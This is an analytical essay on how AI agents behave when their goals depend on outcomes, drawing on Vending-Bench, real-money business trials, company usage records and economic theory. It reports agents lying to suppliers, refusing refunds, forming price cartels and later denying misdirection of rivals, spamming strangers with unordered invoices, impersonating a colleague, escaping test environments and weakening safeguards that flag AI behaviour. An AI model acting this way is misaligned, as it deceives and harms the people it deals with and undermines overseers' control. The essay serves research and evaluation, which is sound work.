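Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email and moves it from a storeroom to the machine. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance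 at the end of the year, which excludes the value of unsold stock.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A conference slide from AI Engineer (2026) lists 2,000 turns for a run and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks, which include hard programming tasks.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with approximate balances that the Japanese site TechFeed gives for a July round.

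| Model | Balance alone | Balance with two rivals | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
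| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | Suggested a minimum price, then sold below it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |

Every model tested both with and without rivals earned 12% to 37% less when it had rivals. The rivals' choices therefore had a large effect on the score. Because an agent could try to change those choices by email, the rivals were part of its goal's causal footprint.

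These balances have few points of comparison. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) gives $844 as the human baseline for the original Vending-Bench, but the second version has different suppliers and scoring. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The best score has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month, and at that rate agents would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. Dollars and hours are different scales, and a single machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, so this growth is hard to compare with a time horizon that doubles every few months.

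### Whether the score rewarded lies and price agreements

In one run, Opus 5.5 asked its supplier to sell it a soda for $1.00, and the supplier refused. On day 6, while paying $1.35, Opus 5.5 falsely told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

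The score gave the model a clear reason to do this, since an email can change what a supplier believes, which affects the cost of stock and therefore the balance. The false statements were probably not memory errors. Andon Labs counts one as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

The score also gave agents a reason to mistreat customers. A refund costs money, so refusing one leaves the agent with a higher balance unless the refund would have brought the customer back. GPT-6 Sol made money by selling stock that it had promised to withdraw.

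Agents had more parties to influence when they had rivals. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got all three competitors to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When one competitor ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

A price agreement raises an agent's profit because customers have nowhere cheaper to go. Sending rivals to expensive suppliers helps less directly, since Andon Labs doesn't score an agent on how badly its rivals do. But rivals with higher costs are likely to charge more, and some of their customers may switch to the agent. An agent also has a reason to break a price agreement, because it gains most when everyone else keeps to the agreed price and it charges slightly less. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in the July round,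 as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes, and it finished first.

Claude Fable 5 made the clearest attempt to gain power over another agent. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Control over a competitor was useful to Fable 5 as a means to a goal that someone else had set, which is the reason theories of power-seeking give for why agents seek power.

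However, agents with the same score to aim for behaved very differently. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea every time. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. So deception was useful for raising the score, but an agent could do well without it.

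Much of the difference between models probably comes from their training. But some may come from their rivals, because a cartel needs willing partners and Opus 5.5 played against different rivals from Opus 5.

Good conduct may still reduce earnings. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided most of the misconduct of earlier Claude models and earned less than Opus 4.7. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* offers another explanation for the lower earnings. On its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its memory and had to condense it more than twice as often. It did much better on a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

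Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", which makes any lying harder to interpret. An agent might lie because it takes this instruction literally, or because its training left it inclined to lie whenever money is at stake. The agent tries to make money only because its instructions tell it to, and the test doesn't train the model on its balance, so these results can't show what goals a model would acquire if developers trained it on profit.

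Andon Labs could isolate the effect of the score by running the same year with the same suppliers but judging some agents on the accuracy of their bookkeeping. If those agents stopped lying to suppliers, the profit score would be the likely cause of the lying. In the Vending-Bench rounds, the model changes and the scoring stays the same.

### Lies early and late in the year

Opus 5.5 told its lie about soda on day 6. Grok 4.7 told a similar one on day 303, claiming that a wholesaler charged $2.45 for drinks when the actual price was $2.55. An agent with only a month to trade would have had the same kind of reason to lie, so the incentive doesn't require a long task.

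A lie can save an agent more money in a longer run. Suppose a machine sells 20 sodas a day and a false quote saves 35 cents on each. If the agent gets the discount on day 6, it saves about $2,500 by the end of the year. If it gets the discount on day 303, it saves only about $430. A plan to make a competitor dependent, like Fable 5's, needs even more time to become profitable. In these cases, a longer task strengthens the reason to influence other people, as the formal models suggest it can when those people already affect the score.

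Over a long run, an agent can also turn a single act into a habit. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote in its notes that its policy should be to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs finds that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the original agents used theirs less as time went on. This fits the recent experiments in which agents kept their goals over long runs.

### Simulated suppliers and customers

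Vending-Bench is a closed task in the sense that its suppliers and customers are simulated, its score comes from a balance inside the simulation, and an agent's actions don't affect real prices. The lies are evidence of how an agent might treat real suppliers only if it would behave the same way towards them.

Some agents seem to be able to tell a simulation from a real shop. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the paper, including that each product had a reference price and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it took a supplier's closure for a trap and customer complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Opus 4.6 also appeared to realise that it was in a game, but it organised a cartel. Suspecting a test could therefore make an agent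 either more timid or more ruthless, which makes the effect hard to correct for.

A simulated market may also require less skill with people than a real one. *CEO-BENCH* (2026) has agents run a start-up for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million, but a program following fixed rules made $15.8 million. That program couldn't come up with a new way to win over a customer, yet it beat the best agents, so success in this simulation must depend largely on sound routine decisions.

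Vending-Bench has only one machine, but *AutoVend* (2026) examines how agents' performance changes over time and across businesses of different sizes. Such a design could help separate the length of a task from how much of the world its goal depends on, since a researcher could add suppliers and sites without making the task longer.

Andon Labs has tried to make its simulations more realistic by copying the state of a real business into them. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* calls this a "digital clone". Researchers can then repeat the same situation many times, which they can't do with a real shop.

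### Project Vend and the shops that followed

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent named Claudius, a modified version of Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Claudius lost money, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

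This shop's profit depended on real customers, but they influenced Claudius far more than it influenced them. Andon Labs' other machines had the same problem. Its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money, and none made a meaningful profit even though staff often stepped in, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Wall Street Journal journalists talked an agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

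By the second phase of Project Vend, in December 2025, the shop was making a profit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. Anthropic had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles together, so it is impossible to tell which change made the shop profitable.

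Later agents were harder to fool. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described Vendo, an Andon Labs vending agent in the magazine's office. An editor gave Vendo a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff, and it rejected the request. It also refused when someone asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Its goal of running the shop could explain the second refusal, but Vendo had been turning down improper requests from staff all along and may have treated this as another one. It did lose track of several orders when it received dozens of requests at once.

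Andon Labs then gave agents whole shops to run. In *On Running a Real Business*, published by Andon Market in San Francisco, the shop's AI manager, Luna, describes handling supplier contacts, prices, stock and staff schedules. Luna makes most of these decisions without human input and refers problems such as broken tools or doubts about strategy to a human "Board".

In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone had to remind Luna of the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. An unreliable employee can hurt a shop's profits, so the employee was within the footprint of Luna's goal. The dismissal had a much larger effect on a real person than any lie in Vending-Bench. Even so, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a visitor the next month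 found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast.

A Stockholm café shows that a result can depend on when someone measures it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong sales two weeks after an agent called Mona took over. According to ZenML, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before one of OpenAI's GPT models replaced it. Two weeks of strong sales were a poor guide to the café's profits because a busy café can still lose money.

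### Three short trials with real money

Shops run by different agents in different cities are hard to compare. Three trials in 2026 were more alike because each gave agents a bank account and a few days to make a business grow or earn money.

| | 24 hours | 72 hours | 77 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Bottleneck Labs | Bottleneck Labs | Andon Labs |
| Agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | Seven models | Three models with five businesses each |
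| Starting money | $350 | $300 each | $1,000 per business |
| Task | Grow an existing phone app | Make as much money as possible | Start a business and make a profit |
| New revenue | $0 | $0 | $825.91 |
| Loss | $447 | About $360, plus $2,800 in computing | $2,742, plus computing |

The first two trials suggest that more time gave agents more chances to bother people without helping the agents earn anything. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the app went from 61 users to 66. In the 72-hour trial, agents sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers a total of $12,431, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The longer trial also had seven times as many agents, with different instructions and no existing product, so the extra time is only one possible explanation for the difference. Most of these agents were asleep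 for more than half of the 72 hours, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

Qwen 3.8 issued most of the invoices. It offered to check people's public code for faults. When its email provider limited its messages, it switched to Stripe, a payment company that emails invoices itself, and billed strangers between $49 and $599 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and advertised a CV-writing service to them. One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day.

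The instruction to make money gave both agents a reason to contact as many people as possible, since any of them might pay. Sending the emails cost almost nothing, and annoying the recipients didn't count against the score. After complaints, Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' 77-hour trial, banned unsolicited outreach, and every sale came through Google Ads. This suggests that a simple rule can prevent a lot of harm to strangers even when the goal still depends on them. But the two trials used different models and budgets, so the ban may not fully explain the difference between them.

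*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money, from $18 for one that sold nothing to $503 for one that sold funeral programmes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent little on advertising, and it turned away willing customers, including a Santa actor, because it read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business. An agent that couldn't yet sell at a profit could score best by affecting the world less.

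Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one. A false date could help either agent open an account it needed for trading, so the difference again comes from the models rather than the scoring.

### Raising money in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by AI Digest, gives agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch. In its first season, four agents, each with its own computer, shared a chat room and spent 30 days raising money for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* puts the total at about $2,000, or a little over $8 for each hour of work.

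The donation total depended on strangers' generosity, so the agents' goal depended on everyone they could reach. But the agents spent much of their time writing documents and progress trackers until human moderators urged them to do something else. People could also talk to the agents in the chat room, so the agents raised the $2,000 with human help.

For the Village's first anniversary in 2026, a newer group of agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. They worked almost entirely on their own but collected only $510, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. A strict rule barred them from unsolicited outreach, according to one of the agents (gemini-3-1-pro, in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*). They instead made 29 campaign pages, a YouTube channel and two games, and 17 people donated. The rule may have reduced donations, but the first season also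 benefited from novelty and more help from moderators.

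## Records of what agents do in real use

Researchers chose the agents' goals in the business trials, but AI companies also have records of the work that customers and staff choose to give agents. These records cover far more tasks than any experiment, but the companies publish only summaries, and about half of the recorded work is still programming.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

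Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. In the API records, it can examine individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, but can't reliably link them into complete jobs.

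Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest stretches grew much. The 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

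A near-doubling in three months resembles the growth in METR's time horizons, though those measure task length rather than running time. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

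Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. This makes the user's decisions part of the causal footprint, but it adds only the person who asked for the work and would have judged the result anyway.

A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Those hours may consist of hundreds of short requests, nearly all of which probably concern software.

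### Irreversible actions and people outside the task

The API records cover more kinds of work. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one from its context.

| What Claude was asked to identify | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence | A few per cent each at most |
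| At least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A human apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| An apparently irreversible action | 0.8% |

Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight may be lower.

Anthropic gives no figure for actions that affect people other than the user, and its figure for irreversible actions is a poor substitute. That figure would include an agent deleting the only copy of its user's notes, which affects nobody else, and leave out an agent moving a colleague's meeting, which the colleague can easily move back. Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action, emailing a customer, does affect someone else.

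The share of agents that do something irreversible could also be higher than 0.8%, because Anthropic sampled calls rather than jobs. Long programming jobs therefore count for much more than short exchanges with customers. If a programming agent makes 495 edits to files and a customer-service agent makes five calls, one of which sends an email, only 0.2% of the calls are irreversible, but half of the agents have made one.

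The API records don't show which calls belong to the same run, so they can't be used to tell whether longer runs contain more irreversible actions. If the rate were the same in every run, a run of 1,000 calls would contain eight irreversible actions on average and a run of 10,000 would contain 80, so longer runs would have a wider actual reach. But it could also be that most of the emails came from short runs, while a programming agent made 10,000 calls without contacting anyone.

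Some goals in these records seem to be judged by outcomes. One group of calls was aimed at trading cryptocurrency for profit, with little sign of human direction. The group averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk on Anthropic's ten-point scales. But Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions came from tests. Some customers probably give agents goals that depend on markets, but these records can't show how many.

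### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detailed records of work by the company's own staff. It reports that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest use in January and had grown by August, as had technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced.

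OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and judge the outcome where it could find one. Over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These hours refer to human working time, although Fortune (2026) mistakenly described them as the time the agents took.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

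| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75% of these code-writing tasks as failures. Agents may have completed some of them after a person stepped in. Such help was common on long tasks, according to the September report.

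OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. According to the September report, agents were indeed monitoring more runs than in January. If, for example, researchers delegated only monitoring and coding tasks, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% and 25% respectively, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. The actual rise probably reflects both better agents and better choices about what to give them.

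Both kinds of work depend mainly on the company's own code, machines and staff, so dependence on the outside world explains little of the large difference between them. An agent that watches a training run has to notice when something breaks, while one that writes serving code has to produce a lot of code that works under heavy use.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agent use reached about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days. This total counts agents running at the same time separately. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Total running time can therefore grow quickly while each task remains short. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", so the hours don't show how good the work was.

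Anthropic has a different index, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. In an example from The Rundown AI, Claude finds a fault in a data pipeline, fixes it, tests the fix, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The fix affects colleagues who rely on the pipeline only after the engineer agrees.

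The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is far from automating the process they belong to. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If he is right, agents could do nearly all of the well-specified work in a laboratory while people still dealt with most of the disagreements, competing priorities and outside partners. Growth in delegation would then add many goals that each depend on little of the world. But once agents became reliable enough, a company could also hand over the work between tasks, even if nobody could specify it precisely.

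### The dispute over company-internal horizons

Naam used company data like this to find that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. Google's internal figure comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 13 October 2026.

As a rough check, we can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's October success rates. We treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The fitted slope β is 0.66 and the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, the same as the adjusted OpenAI figure that Faisal reports.

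The 50% horizon is more reliable than the 80% horizon because it falls inside the two-to-four-hour band, while the 80% horizon depends on extending the curve to tasks ten times shorter than those in the band. If METR's 50% horizon for the latest models is about 40 hours, the gap at 50% success is about 18-fold, which is still very large but only about half of Naam's 33-fold gap.

Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the internal figures with an estimated 26.7 hours for the leading 80% horizon on 1 September. That estimate is hard to believe because 50% horizons are typically four to six times longer than 80% ones, which would put the leading 50% horizon at 107 to 160 hours, far above METR's figure of about a work week. The model-matched estimate of nine hours for OpenAI implies a 50% horizon of 36 to 54 hours, which is much closer to METR's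 figure.

Naam records three objections to his comparison:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. Extrapolating from it assumes that a given rise in benchmark scores keeps corresponding to the same rise in hours. Errors here could change the ratios a lot, as the 26.7-hour estimate illustrates.
- Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and it has released less detailed internal data than OpenAI. This could mean that the best agents do better than OpenAI's and Google's. But it can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's models with themselves.
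- Some of the assignments may have been impossible. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were, the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes on the rest. The ratio would fall from 33 to about 16.

Missing instructions are another likely cause, since a researcher may leave out something that everyone on the team knows. In Claude Code, users most often interrupted the agent to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). OpenAI's unassisted success rates would not count a task that succeeded only after such help.

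The gap is therefore good evidence that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do alone in an ordinary research job. But an agent that failed because a researcher forgot to mention a file's location needed only one more sentence from a colleague, and didn't need to deal with customers or rivals.

### External changes as a measure of actual reach

None of these records measures what an agent changed outside its own task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to do so. Its measures of a run's length include actions, tokens, elapsed time and "external mutations", meaning changes to things outside the agent.

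The main example takes place in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Instead of finding Alex, the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and was still waiting for an answer 81 turns later, when the run ended.

In the 22-minute run, the agent took 98 actions, but its only external changes were renaming the account and misdirecting the message. Its success depended on Alex, whom it never contacted, so Alex was in the footprint but outside the agent's actual reach. The renamed account was within that reach but outside the footprint, because changing it did nothing to help the agent get the code.

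Most of the run's length came from waiting. If the agent had waited another ten hours, the run would have been far longer, but the agent would have made the same two changes. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can also make an agent use eighty operations on a task that needs twenty.

Counting external changes would therefore measure something that task length and running time do not. A simple rule would be to count whatever would still be different elsewhere if the agent's workspace were restored from a backup after the run. Restoring the backup would undo edits to the agent's own program, but not a sent message, a changed price or a renamed account in a shared system. One command that emails a thousand people should count as a thousand changes, since otherwise emailing a whole city could count as one.

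The number alone would still be misleading. Two changes in 22 minutes is about 5.5 an hour, which is about the same rate per agent as in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour business trial, where seven agents sent 2,797 emails. But the emails went to real people, many of whom didn't want them, while the renamed account belonged to an invented company. A useful record would note who each change affected, whether the task required it and whether someone could reverse it.

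With such records, a company could compare one-hour and forty-hour tasks of the same kind. If agents made no more external changes in long programming jobs than in short ones, task length alone would not be widening their actual reach. If they made many more, the company would still have to check whether those changes helped the agents succeed. An agent can also have a large effect through few changes, for example by sending one very persuasive message to a regulator.

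Longer runs may cause more accidental changes. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate each run. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An agent with access to other people's systems could make many changes between the error and its discovery. But the sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often long runs go wrong.

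Wang and colleagues also estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In the simulated company, a restored agent might have looked for the right colleague, but the account would still have had its new name.

### Real systems reached from contained tests

In 2026, several companies found that agents had acted on systems well outside their assigned tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.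 It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to its September report. EconoTimes reports that two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

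A security test has a narrow goal, such as getting into one practice machine. Entering a stranger's system may not help achieve that goal, in which case the system is outside the goal's footprint even though the agent has accessed or changed it. A fixed check limits what an agent can gain by affecting outsiders, but it doesn't stop the agent from affecting them by mistake.

In other cases, breaking into the outside system might raise the agent's score, for example if the system contained the answer to the test. The system would then be part of the footprint, even though the test's designers never intended it to be. A safeguard that can stop an agent before it finishes is also part of the footprint, and the agent may have a reason to weaken it.

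The tests with an open internet connection were not closed tasks, though their designers believed they were. The mistake was in the environment and would have been there whether the test took ten minutes or ten hours. A benchmark result labelled as closed should come with evidence that someone checked both the scoring and whether the agent could reach anything outside the test environment.

Both companies responded by restricting what agents could reach. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

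## Economic theory on buying a deliverable or a result

Companies mostly give AI agents work that someone can inspect when it is finished. A company that wants higher sales could keep ordering such work, such as adverts and web pages, or it could pay someone for the extra sales and let them choose the method. Economists studied this choice long before AI agents existed, as part of the principal-agent problem. In that problem, a principal wants something done, and an agent does it but doesn't want exactly what the principal wants. This section calls them the buyer and the worker to avoid confusion with AI agents.

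### A bonus for finishing the kitchen on time

Delays in home building are common and disruptive, yet few contracts include a bonus for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that such a bonus would draw the builder's attention away from careful work and good advice, which the homeowner also wants but which are hard to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and has no preference about which parts of the job to focus on. The builder can therefore follow the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, the builder loses money on every hour of careful work and so focuses only on speed. If a kitchen built without care is worth nothing, a fixed fee is better than any bonus, even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

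In other jobs, a bonus draws away only some of the worker's attention. The best bonus for the measured part is then

bonus = (B₁ − d·B₂) / (1 + r·k·σ²)

B₁ is the value to the buyer of an extra hour of measured work, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work. For each extra hour of measured work, the worker does d fewer hours of unmeasured work. The denominator depends on the worker's dislike of risk (r), how quickly extra work becomes a burden (k) and the random error in the measurement (σ²). If B₁ is £30, B₂ is £50 and d is 0.6, each extra hour of measured work gains the buyer £30 but loses £30 of unmeasured work, so the best bonus is zero, however accurate the measurement.

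The buyer can also divide the work by how easy it is to measure. In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results, one worker gets all the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another gets the rest. The buyer can also replace rewards with rules. A salesperson on commission can safely have a lot of freedom during office hours, while an employee on a fixed wage needs more restrictions.

### Measures that differ from what the buyer values

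Sometimes the buyer can measure only something related to the goal, such as clicks instead of sales. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that contracts based on such measures generally fail to produce the best possible work, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. How far the work falls short depends on how closely the measure follows the buyer's goal.

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) uses a simple version of this model. An hour's effort always has the same value to the buyer, but the measure overstates that value on some jobs and understates it on others. Only the worker knows which jobs it overstates, so the worker puts the most effort into those. Similarly, an advertising agency paid per click might favour websites where people click by accident.

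Suppose the exaggeration factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of v. With a standard cost of effort, the buyer should pay 1/(1 + v) of the full rate, and the net gain from the work shrinks by the same factor. If v is 1, the buyer should pay half the full rate and gets half the possible gain, and paying a higher rate would reduce that gain.

### Canada, Armenia and a choice of advertising

Prendergast's paper mainly explains why buyers often pay for results in the most unpredictable settings. The older theory suggests the opposite, because luck has a large effect on results in those settings and workers want compensation for the risk. Prendergast imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to build in Canada, so it tells the manager there what to do and pays a salary. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide what to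 do and ties the pay to the project's profit.

In the model, the worker knows which of several activities would be most useful, but the buyer doesn't. The worker also enjoys one activity slightly more than the others. If the buyer checks only effort, the worker will work hard at the enjoyable activity, whether or not it is the most useful. Paying for output gives the worker a reason to choose the most useful one.

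For example, a tent company could advertise in walking magazines or in online videos. The two look equally good to the company, but the profit from each varies independently around the same average, with a standard deviation σ of £10,000. An agency knows which is better this year. If the profits follow a normal distribution, choosing the better one earns on average σ/√π more than choosing blindly, or about £5,600. Suppose checking that the agency did the specified work costs £1,000, and measuring the profit from the adverts costs £4,000. Paying for the result is worthwhile, because the better choice gains more than the extra £3,000.

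If σ were only £4,000, choosing the better option would gain about £2,300, so the company should order one kind of advert. A third, equally uncertain option would raise the gain to about £3,400 and make it worth paying for results again. Paying for results therefore suits complicated jobs with many possible approaches, as long as the buyer can measure the overall result well.

The evidence partly supports Prendergast. All three sharecropping studies in his survey found that farmers kept a larger share of the harvest where returns were more uncertain. Three of the five franchising studies found that franchise owners, who keep most of their shop's profit, were more common in riskier settings, and the other two found no relationship. Studies of company executives showed no clear pattern.

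The result can reverse if uncertainty also makes the measure easier to manipulate. Prendergast's example is a surgeon who earns more when fewer patients die. The surgeon could avoid risky patients, and colleagues would find this harder to spot in experimental surgery than in routine appendix operations.

### How AI agents differ from the workers in these models

| Assumption about a human worker | What differs for an AI agent | What this changes for the buyer |
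|---|---|---|
| Dislikes uncertain pay | The company selling the agent's work receives the money and bears the risk | Paying for results costs less |
| Has limited attention and finds extra work a burden | More copies can work at once, for the price of the computing | Measured work need not crowd out the rest |
| Enjoys some activities more than others | An agent may have habits from training, but has no obvious need for a reward to give them up | There is less need to reward results |
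| Is expensive to watch | Software can record every step, and another model can check the record | Specified work becomes cheaper to buy |

The difference between the buyer's and the worker's preferences matters most. Prendergast points out that if workers don't care which activity they do, the buyer can let them choose and check only their effort. They will choose the most profitable activity even if they aren't rewarded for profit. An AI agent that simply follows instructions would likewise have no preference between activities, so a company could let it choose between magazines and videos without giving it a stake in the sales.

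The seller may still have preferences. A seller that charges for computing time gains from methods that use a lot of it, so the buyer may prefer to pay for results. But paying for results gives an incentive to the seller, not to its AI agents. These theories therefore make a stronger case for paying the seller by results than for giving its agents goals that depend on those results.

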